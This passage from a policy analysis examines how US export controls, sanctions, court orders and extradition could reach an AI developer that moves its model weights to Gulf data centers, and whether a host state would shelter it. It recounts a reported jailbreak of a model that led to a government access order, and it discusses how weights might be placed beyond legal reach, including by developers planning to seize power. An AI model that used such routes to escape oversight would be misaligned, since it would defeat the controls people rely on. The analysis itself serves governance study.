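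Export controls would first affect the American companies that help run the site. Oracle is OpenAI's partner in running Stargate UAE. If BIS put OpenAI's Emirati subsidiary on the Entity List, Oracle would need a license to send the subsidiary software or technical data. It would have a strong reason to comply, because it has far more to lose in the United States than in Abu Dhabi. Unless OpenAI or G42 had trained people to take over, the site could be in trouble within days, long before it ran short of chips.

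## Legal power over model weights, money and people abroad

Cutting off chips and repairs would take months to hurt a data center in Abu Dhabi. Orders about a company's files, money and people can work much faster, because the managers who receive them have homes, bank accounts and careers in the United States. The best evidence of this speed is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models.

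### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

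On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to give any "foreign person" access to it. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Foreign persons included anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also locked out some of Anthropic's engineers. Because the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, by midnight.

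The two sides disagree about why this happened. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos and that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

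Anthropic denies this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in their first call officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Anthropic later tested the technique on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others can easily check the claim. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

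Lutnick's letter doesn't settle the matter. It cited a rule about foreign military intelligence but gave no reason and, as Gizmodo pointed out, didn't mention cybersecurity. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

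Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised officials earlier access to new models and "significant" computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

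### Doubts about the legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS had also used against Nvidia's chip sales to China. Such letters usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers a small group of countries, including China and Russia, but his order also applied to Canadians and Germans. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

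A bigger problem for the government was that it had to show that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release, since BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't one.

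The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison seems fair, although distilling a frontier model could matter far more than copying an ordinary program.

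Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a narrower theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might be an export. This could justify blocking some answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones.

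BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Remote Access Security Act would change that. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), but it still wasn't law on November 18, when the law firm WilmerHale published *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. But in its November rule on Chinese customers of foreign data centers, BIS claimed part of that power without waiting for Congress.

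The courts had little chance to rule on the June order. Legion LegalTech, a company whose staff in Canada had lost access, sued on June 23 and claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The controls ended a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

### Why Anthropic obeyed

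Anthropic thought the order was wrong and had good legal arguments against it, but complied in under seven hours. Deliberately violating the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and openly defying the Commerce Department would have deterred investors. A company with its staff, revenue and investors in the United States will usually obey such an order before contesting it.

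Anthropic's own employees carried out the order by switching off the models, which the Commerce Department had no means of doing itself. The threat to Anthropic's managers worked well enough without a physical chokepoint, so the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes too far in arguing that export controls only work where there is one and that a model in the cloud doesn't have one. But managers who planned to defy the government would have prepared for the threat, perhaps by moving abroad or finding other sources of money. The events of June 2026 provide no evidence about how such managers would behave.

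It may also have given honest companies a reason to prepare. Stefanie Kam, a China specialist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Bloomberg that American firms could adapt to a narrow directive but that a sweeping one "risks pushing innovation offshore", according to Insurance Journal.

### A copy of the weights that is already abroad

The law is clearer on weights than on remote use. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", so sending them to Abu Dhabi is an export, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco download them is probably a deemed export. The government can require a license for either, but at present it generally doesn't.

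The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to export some model weights. It put weights on the control list if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that anyone could download, as Lennart Heim, then at RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. By September 2025, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated took about five times that many operations, so the rule would have covered that year's leading closed models. Heim added that the rule had broad exemptions, but trusted companies' foreign data centers would have had to meet security standards for storing weights, which he called unprecedented.

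According to The Legal 500, the controls on weights ended when BIS withdrew the rule in November 2026. Companies can usually export technology that is on no control list to friendly countries without a license. An American developer could therefore probably copy its best model to Abu Dhabi today without asking permission, unless it has received a letter forbidding this. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Without it, a model trained from scratch at Stargate UAE might fall outside the export rules altogether.

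Suppose a developer already has a copy of its model weights in Abu Dhabi when it receives a letter like Lutnick's, which covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers and releases to foreigners. The letter would stop the developer from sending the copy to Riyadh, handing it to G42 or opening it to Emirati engineers. It would not clearly stop the developer's American staff from running the model there for the company's own purposes. It also would not require them to delete the file, because the export was legal when it happened.

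The government could do even less if an Emirati company already owned a copy. The export rules still apply to American technology that foreigners own, so the company would need permission to send the weights to China, for example. But it could probably keep running the model on its own machines without breaking any American rule. If the original transfer had required a license, the government could have granted one on condition that the company delete the weights when told to, but no license is required.

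BIS could close this gap in a day by putting weights back on the control list. But a new rule would apply only to future exports, so a company that expected one would have a strong reason to send a copy abroad first.

### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Woodruff counts among the main tools for keeping a company in the country. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, would probably not prevent this, because an order against sending weights abroad would be a prohibition, not a tax.

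The act's exemption for information may be a more important limit. Since 1988, the act has barred the president from using it to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and films. Congress broadened the exemption in 1994 to cover material in any format. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked President Trump's emergency orders against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress later passed a law specifically about such apps, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

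Nobody knows whether weights count as informational materials. A developer would argue that they are a file of numbers distilled from text and images, much of which the exemption would cover on its own. Legion made a similar argument about Fable in its lawsuit. The government would answer that people use weights as a machine and don't read them. It could add that the Treasury Department applies the exemption only to finished works, while a running model produces new text for each customer. The exemption doesn't cover exports that the government already controls for certain security reasons, so putting weights back on the control list might weaken the developer's case.

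The exemption would do little to protect the company's money. Even if a judge ruled that it covered model weights as it covers films, the government could still forbid American banks from paying for the computers that ran the weights.

### Whether code is speech

*Bernstein v. United States* is the leading case behind Thomas Knapp's claim that AI models are protected speech. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one in his favor. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so a license requirement that let officials refuse almost at will was an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

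The decision is a weaker precedent than people often suppose. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its encryption rules before any rehearing took place. The panel had confined its ruling to source code and left open whether object code is speech. Weights look more like object code, because nobody can read a trillion numbers as an explanation. In 2001, the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

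Bernstein also wanted to publish. A developer that sends a secret file to its own data center isn't telling anyone anything, so it would have trouble claiming that an export ban silenced it. The argument would be much stronger if the developer published its weights online. The export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has published, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception in June. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic had published answers from Fable but never Fable itself. Publishing the weights would put a model beyond the reach of any government, but it would also give the model to all the company's rivals. That may suit someone who wants to defeat a safety rule, but it would make little sense for someone planning to seize power with a model that nobody else has.

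### Reaching the weights through the company

The government may not need a law about weights if it has power over whoever stores them. In 2013, American prosecutors in a drug case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won in the appeals court, which held that the warrant couldn't reach data stored in Ireland. While the case was before the Supreme Court in 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is in the United States or abroad. Microsoft employees could retrieve the Dublin emails from the United States, so storing them in Ireland no longer put them out of a warrant's reach.

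Prosecutors with a warrant could likewise use the act to get weights that a developer keeps on an American provider's servers in the Emirates. The provider could hand over a copy without the developer's help. But prosecutors would have to be investigating a crime, and the act doesn't oblige the provider to decrypt anything, so the copy could be useless if only the developer held the encryption keys. The act also requires only disclosure. To get the original deleted or switched off, the government would need another order, such as a sanction that forbids the provider to serve the developer.

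How far a US court could get therefore depends on who holds the copy.

| Who holds the copy in Abu Dhabi | Whom a US court could order to act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own American staff | The developer and each employee | They refuse, or have already given a copy to someone else |
| An American cloud provider | The provider | The developer has encrypted the weights, or Emirati law forbids the provider to comply |
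| An Emirati company with business in the United States | Perhaps that company | It would rather lose its American business than defy its own government |
| An agency of the Emirati government | Probably nobody, because foreign governments have broad immunity in US courts | The Emirati government refuses to cooperate |

A judge could also try to take over the developer itself by appointing a receiver, a lawyer who takes control of a company's property. In 2009 a federal court in Dallas appointed one over the worldwide assets of Allen Stanford, an American financier accused of a giant fraud. A court in Antigua, where his bank was based, appointed separate liquidators, and the two sides fought for years over money in Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A receiver for an AI developer could dismiss its managers in California within a day. The receiver would probably need recognition from an Emirati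 court or registry as the owner's representative before dismissing the managers of its Emirati subsidiary.

### Freezing money

The Treasury Department can put a foreign company or person on its list of blocked persons. American banks must then freeze the blocked party's money, and no American may do business with that party without permission. The block extends automatically to any company in which blocked persons own 50% or more. If the Treasury blocked a developer's parent company, the parent's wholly owned Emirati subsidiary would be blocked too. A joint venture in which G42 held 60% would be blocked only if the Treasury named it separately.

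IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property being frozen, but an American company's accounts in California might still qualify. In 2002, a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them. A developer with Gulf investors and foreign landlords might well meet that test. The appeals court that covers California ruled in 2011 that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets, but getting a warrant would probably delay a freeze by days at most.

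The power reaches beyond American banks because banks abroad depend on the dollar. A bank in Abu Dhabi that sends dollars to a supplier in Taiwan normally does so through an account at a bank in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and lost the right to process some dollar payments for a year. This power also extends to the Emirates. The United States and Britain sanctioned the Russian bank MTS in February 2023, and about five weeks later the Emirati central bank canceled the license of MTS's new Abu Dhabi branch.

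A freeze would be disastrous for a developer that depends on subscriptions, because most of its customers pay with American cards or through American app stores. Keeping the machines in Abu Dhabi running would cost less than keeping the company running, and the host could pay for them in its own currency. At full load for a year, the 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $123 million at an assumed price of 7 cents each. Two hundred engineers at $1 million each would add $200 million. Mubadala, one of several Abu Dhabi state funds, manages more than $300 billion, so about a tenth of a percent of its assets would cover a year's power and wages. With the host paying all the bills, the developer would lose its independence long before a freeze stopped the model.

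### Contempt, indictment and extradition

If a company ignores a court order, the judge can hold it in contempt, fine it for each day of delay and jail managers until they obey. American citizens don't escape this by living abroad. In the 1920s the oil executive Harry Blackmer stayed in France to avoid testifying about the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A court fined him $60,000 and, to cover the fine, seized property he had left in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1932.

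The case of Marc Rich, a commodities trader, shows the limits of these powers. In the early 1980s, a New York grand jury demanded records from his company in Switzerland for a tax investigation. When the company refused, a judge fined it $50,000 a day. The Swiss government then seized the documents to keep them in the country. The company kept paying the fines to protect its valuable American business, and in 1984 Rich's companies pleaded guilty and paid about $200 million in all. Rich himself had moved to Switzerland, which refused to extradite him after his 1983 indictment because it didn't regard tax and sanctions offenses as grounds for extradition. He was still free when President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001.

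A defiant developer could split in the same way, with the American company pleading guilty and paying penalties while a few leaders kept working abroad. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia has an extradition treaty with the United States, so no such treaty obliges them to hand anyone over. The Emirates can still extradite people under their own law, but generally only for conduct that is also a crime there. Fraud or theft would qualify, but violating an American order about an AI model might not.

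The Emirates can also expel a foreigner. In June 2020, police in Dubai arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian Instagram celebrity known as Hushpuppi, whom the FBI wanted for online fraud. By early July he was before a court in Chicago. The Emirati government could therefore hand over the developer's leaders with little delay, even though it has no extradition treaty with the United States. It could also protect them by making them citizens, because the Emirati constitution forbids extraditing citizens. Since 2021 the country has been able to naturalize foreign investors, scientists and other specialists.

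An indictment would restrict people abroad even if no country extradited them. The State Department can revoke the passport of an American who is wanted for a felony, and the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, so travel would be risky. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei, at American request while she was changing planes in Vancouver. Even with the support of Huawei and the Chinese government, she spent almost three years on bail there before a deal with prosecutors let her go home. An American engineer with family at home would have to weigh the same risk, without that support, against keeping a job at a data center in Abu Dhabi, and the site couldn't run for long without such engineers.

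## Whether a host government would protect the company or take it over

American courts and sanctions can pressure a company's leaders abroad and freeze its money, but only the host government can lawfully send police into the data center. If a frontier developer at Stargate UAE defied Washington, the Emirati government could hand the company over, protect it, or protect it and take control of it.

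| Course | The company's leaders | The chips | The model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the company over | Leave the country or face arrest | Stand idle or go to an operator Washington trusts | US officials receive or delete them |
| Shelter it | Keep running the company | Run whatever the company chooses | Only the company has the keys |
| Shelter and control it | Need official approval for important decisions | Run the government's work first | The government has a copy |

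The host government could delay its decision by asking Washington for documents, promising a legal review and letting the data centers keep running. For a few weeks, this would look like protection. The government could also copy the weights before expelling the company. That might suit the Emirates best, since they would keep the model and repair their relations with Washington.

### The host as a new master

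A developer in California can sue the government, appeal to Congress or threaten to build its next data center elsewhere. If it broke with Washington and moved to the United Arab Emirates, it would depend on the government there for electricity, visas, police protection and probably wages. Its leaders couldn't go home without risking arrest, and they couldn't ship its chips to a third country without the host's permission. If Emirati officials asked for a copy of the weights, the company would have little to bargain with.

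The economist Raymond Vernon described in the early 1970s how foreign investors lose their bargaining power once they have built something they can't move. Economists now call this the obsolescing bargain.

Both likely Gulf hosts have taken control of foreign companies' oil operations. Four American companies owned Aramco, which produced nearly all Saudi oil, until the Saudi government bought 25% in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974 and took the rest by 1980. Abu Dhabi held 60% of its main oil concessions by the end of 1974. The governments paid, the foreign companies stayed on as partners or contractors, and the US government didn't stop the takeovers.

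A company that left to escape American rules would also have fewer legal defenses. Anthropic challenged its "supply chain risk" label in court, and one federal appeals court ruled for the company and another against it, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). The Emirates' Federal National Council can only advise the country's rulers. Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser, would judge whether OpenAI was a security problem, and he also controls G42, which is building OpenAI's data center there and would probably be its landlord.

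The host would therefore gain more from the company's move than the company would. The company would get some time to keep running its model, while the host could get the model, the machines, and engineers who know how to improve it. The host could also send the company's leaders home if they became difficult. If the leaders had planned to use the model to seize power, they would have given it to a government that already had an army.

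This argument is strong, but the comparison with oil is weak in one respect. An oilfield stays valuable after the foreign engineers leave, while a model loses much of its value once rivals train better ones. A host that wanted the next model would need the researchers to keep working willingly, so it might leave them considerable freedom. It would also worry about driving away other foreign companies, since Microsoft and Oracle would reconsider operating in the Emirates if the state took over an American company.

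Contracts and encryption also offer some protection. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone, applies English common law and has foreign judges, so a developer could sign its agreements there. But those courts hear civil and commercial cases, and UAE criminal law still applies inside the zone. Encryption can stop a thief from reading stored weights, but the host government could demand the keys from engineers in the country.

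A host government seems less likely to take over the company openly than to gain quiet control, which most employees might never notice. It could perhaps do this through a board seat, a veto over new releases and a promise from the company to run government work first.

### What the Emirates would lose by defying Washington

The Emirates need American chips, and they have already changed their behavior to get them. In late 2023, G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, to keep its access to American technology. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the investment as part of a system in which state-linked funds supply money and American partners supply technology.

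The Emirates have also refused American demands about Huawei. In December 2021, they suspended talks on a $23 billion purchase of American weapons, including F-35 fighter jets. One reported sticking point was that Washington wanted Huawei removed from their phone networks. They had just ordered 80 French Rafale jets, so they had another supplier of fighter jets. G42 probably gave way two years later because no other country could sell it chips as good as Nvidia's.

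The 2025 US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, the agreement behind the Abu Dhabi campus, ties the site to American approval. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the two governments are to tighten checks on who uses the computing power, which they reserve for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The Emirates also promised to prevent diversion. It is unclear whether a developer that had defied Washington would still count as an approved user, but the Emirates could hardly decide that alone.

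American forces operate from Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates have needed American help more since Iran attacked them this year. In late October, ExxonMobil and Chevron canceled their executives' trips to an oil conference in Abu Dhabi over security concerns, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. A government that fears more missile attacks has good reason to avoid a dispute with the country that helps it shoot the missiles down.

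Washington could also freeze Emirati investments in the United States. The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there, and their agreement with OpenAI includes investment in American Stargate sites, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Pledges of that size often shrink, but even a tenth of this one would be $140 billion.

The United States also has something to lose in a dispute with the Emirates. The UAE Embassy's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and US President participate in UAE–US Business* lists agreements for up to $60 billion of American investment in Emirati energy projects, by companies including ExxonMobil and Occidental. The agreements would give the Emirates allies in Washington, though those allies would be more useful for softening a punishment than for winning approval to shelter a fugitive company.

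### What the Emirates would gain by sheltering a company

G42's part in the Abu Dhabi campus gives the Emirates a direct interest in keeping the chips in use. If G42 owns them, an American order to stop OpenAI's models would leave G42 with idle chips that lose value every month. But G42 could rent the chips to another customer, so it has more reason to protect the site than OpenAI.

The state's use of the models creates a second interest. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organizations signed four agreements, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026):

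- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, with G42's subsidiary Inception42 as a partner.
- Abu Dhabi's government will turn some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can check permit applications against.
- Mubadala, the state investment fund, will use the models to analyze investments.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years spreading AI through government, business and education.

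What exists so far is more modest than the announcements suggest. According to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, the government project consists of a single pilot that checks food imports, and officials still make the final decisions.

The location of the computers matters more for a dispute with Washington. ADNOC's system will run on computers inside the Emirates, and the food-import pilot already does. Some version of an OpenAI model therefore seems to be running there now, presumably outside Stargate UAE, since nobody has confirmed that site is operating. It is unclear which models these are, who owns the chips, and whether anyone outside OpenAI could copy the weights.

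If ADNOC comes to plan its oil production with these models, an American shutdown would hurt the Emirates' main industry. Anthropic's foreign customers went through one in June, and Prospect expects it to push governments toward AI systems of their own. The Emirati government would then want the service to continue, with or without OpenAI's leaders, and could keep the local copy of the models while letting the United States take the executives.

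Investment gives the Emirates a third interest, though a smaller one than the headlines suggest. In October, several Emirati funds, including MGX, discussed investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI, according to *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* (Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, 2026). CNBC reported that the investment might come with extra computing capacity in the Emirates, according to *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (The Paypers, 2026). *OpenAI negocia até US$ 30 bilhões com investidores dos Emirados* (Exame, 2026) notes that CNBC had a single source for the talks on capacity and didn't report a finished deal.

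The round then shrank as investors grew less enthusiastic about AI companies. By November 6, OpenAI had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The total could reach $20 billion, and a group of Emirati investors had joined, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Two investors told Reuters that MGX had taken part (CNA, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). The Emirati share isn't public. Even the full $10 billion would buy only about 0.8% of the company, enough to give the Emirates an interest in OpenAI's success but little say as shareholders.

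A smaller developer would be easier to influence this way. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February, 15% of a $20 billion round, which made it a significant minority shareholder according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Those shares were due to become SpaceX shares after the two companies merged, so Humain now has a smaller share of the combined company. Luma AI, a startup that makes image and video models, raised $900 million in 2025 and planned a two-gigawatt cluster with Humain, according to Clark's *Import AI 436* (2025). A company like Luma could hardly afford such a cluster alone, and if Humain owned most of the machines, Luma would have to do much of what Humain asked.

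Prestige also gives the Emirates a reason to shelter OpenAI. OpenAI promised that the Emirates would be the first country with ChatGPT nationwide, and Abu Dhabi wants to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government. President Sheikh Mohamed received Sam Altman in September 2025 with Sheikh Tahnoun present (The National, *President Sheikh Mohamed receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2025). Rod Solaimani, OpenAI's policy lead for the region, traces the relationship to talks in 2023 (WAM, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). Losing OpenAI would embarrass people at the top of the state. But much of the prestige comes from being America's chosen partner in AI, and sheltering a company from America would end that status.

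### How much the company would have to offer

As a rough illustration, suppose the Emirates value their relations with Washington at 100 points and would lose all of that by sheltering the company. Suppose being its patron would be worth 1,000 points if it came to dominate AI. The Emirates would then gain on average by sheltering the company if they thought its chance of dominating AI was above 10%.

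If the Emirates could also keep a copy of the weights, worth 40 points even if the company failed, the threshold would fall to 6%. If Washington offered a reward worth 50 points for handing the company over, the threshold would rise to 11%. The points are invented, but they illustrate why the kind of dispute matters. A company that had fled a safety rule would offer the Emirates almost no chance of a great prize, so they would probably side with Washington. They might be tempted to protect a company with a long lead over its rivals.

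That company would have trouble making its promise believable, because the Emirates' rulers would know that it wouldn't need them once it dominated AI. They would want control of the company before they took the risk of protecting it, so the company most likely to be protected is also the one most likely to be taken over.

### Data embassies

Some countries are considering giving up part of their legal power over foreign data by allowing data embassies, which would make it harder for them to protect an AI developer from its home government. A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that a host country agrees to treat as being under another country's law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement between the two governments. It holds backups of Estonian state records, and Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's consent.

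Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law on cloud services for foreign customers, which puts their data under the law and courts of their own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment in April 2025. It is unclear whether the kingdom has since enacted it. The draft provides for three kinds of hub:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, much like Estonia's site in Luxembourg.
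- In an extended hub, a company runs the data center under an agreement with the foreign government, whose law applies there.
- In a virtual hub, a cloud provider stores its customers' content under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi authorities have accepted.

Suppose OpenAI stored its weights with Oracle in a Saudi virtual hub under American law. The weights would be a customer's content, and an American judge could order Oracle to hand them over or delete them. Oracle could not refuse by saying that Saudi law forbade it to comply, as it might in an ordinary Saudi data center, because Saudi Arabia would have agreed in advance that American law applied.

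A data embassy would thus extend the home state's legal reach, so a developer trying to escape Washington would avoid an American one. It might prefer a hub under the law of a third country likely to resist American requests. But the host decides which countries' laws to accept, and Washington could make chip licenses depend on that choice. American officials could also ask that American law apply at the Abu Dhabi campus in return for more chips.

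The promise would still depend on the host's willingness to keep it. Saudi police and power companies would remain just outside the hub, and the kingdom could withdraw from the arrangement in a crisis. Withdrawing would at least openly breach an agreement with the United States, which would do the kingdom more damage than claiming that the law is unclear.

### Marc Rich in Switzerland

No government has yet had to decide what to do with an AI developer that has fled its home country. The closest older precedent is the case of Marc Rich, whom Switzerland refused to extradite even though the United States badly wanted him. From 1983, Switzerland had Rich and his company's records, but the United States could still fine the company and act against its American subsidiary and customers.

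The company first tried to move its money out of reach. In mid-1983, as the daily fines began, it sold the American subsidiary to one of Rich's partners, but the judge treated the sale as a ruse. That August, American agents stopped a Swissair plane in New York and removed two trunks of company papers. Swiss law makes it a crime to give business secrets to a foreign government, so the Swiss kept the remaining records and wanted Washington to request them under the two countries' legal assistance treaty.

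The company gave in to American demands in 1984 to protect its business in the United States, but Switzerland never extradited Rich himself. He ran his trading house from the Swiss town of Zug for another decade, then sold it to its managers, who renamed it Glencore, now one of the largest commodity traders in the world.

The case is good evidence that a host can protect a person from American pressure for many years. It also counts against the idea that a host always takes control of what it shelters, since the Swiss government didn't try to run Rich's business. But the government had little reason to, because a trading house consists mostly of contracts, credit and its employees' connections, and Switzerland already collected taxes from this one.

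An AI developer would be in a much weaker position than Rich was. Rich needed no American equipment to trade oil, and Switzerland didn't rely on American troops or chips. Swiss officials could protect him without taking his side because they were applying their ordinary secrecy and extradition laws. Washington could wait, since a tax fugitive in Zug embarrassed it but didn't threaten it. It would press the Emirates far harder over a model it thought dangerous.

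### Nexperia between the Netherlands and China

The Dutch government took control of a foreign-owned company in 2025, though the Netherlands has far stronger courts and a freer press than the Emirates. The company, Nexperia, is based in Nijmegen, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics, and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In late September, the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War-era law to take control, fearing that Nexperia's knowledge and factories would leave Europe, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). In October, a court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, over claims of mismanagement and placed the shares with an administrator.

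That gave the Dutch authorities the headquarters, the European factories and a majority of votes. China had the factory that turns Nexperia's wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, into finished products. China blocked exports from that factory, and car makers including Honda had to stop some production. It lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October. In November, the Dutch government gave up its control as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

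The minister gave way, probably because China could hurt European industry within weeks, but in February 2026 the court kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation that it expected to take more than six months. By then Nexperia had split into a Chinese part and a part covering Europe and Southeast Asia. The Chinese part said headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and headquarters said the Chinese part ignored its instructions.

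Each side has since gone to its own country's courts. Wingtech and its holding company announced a claim of about €1 billion in Guangdong in May, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion. It has also won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

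On November 11, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling "has no legal effect within China", according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Chinese police will not enforce the order, but it still seems to hurt the company. Wingtech's shares fell 8.6% the following Monday and had lost more than 70% over the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

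After a year of dispute, neither government controls all of Nexperia, and the court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake in it. Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

An AI developer with a site in Abu Dhabi could split in the same way. Nexperia's managers in China obeyed the authorities who could enter their factory, and the managers of an Emirati subsidiary might do the same, even if the board in San Francisco ordered otherwise. Washington also influenced Nexperia from a distance. Zhang's lawyer told the court that the company had explored selling its European factories to reduce its risk of being put on an American blacklist, a plan that Zhang had kept from other executives.

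A divided AI developer would suffer less at first than Nexperia did. Nexperia's Chinese factory needed European wafers, while a data center with a full copy of the weights can run a model without its headquarters. The Emirati half would still fall behind without new chips. The Emirates also couldn't retaliate as China did. Cutting off a small share of OpenAI's computing power would annoy American customers but wouldn't stop American factories, and threatening oil supplies would put the Emirates' own income at risk.

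### Manus between China and Singapore

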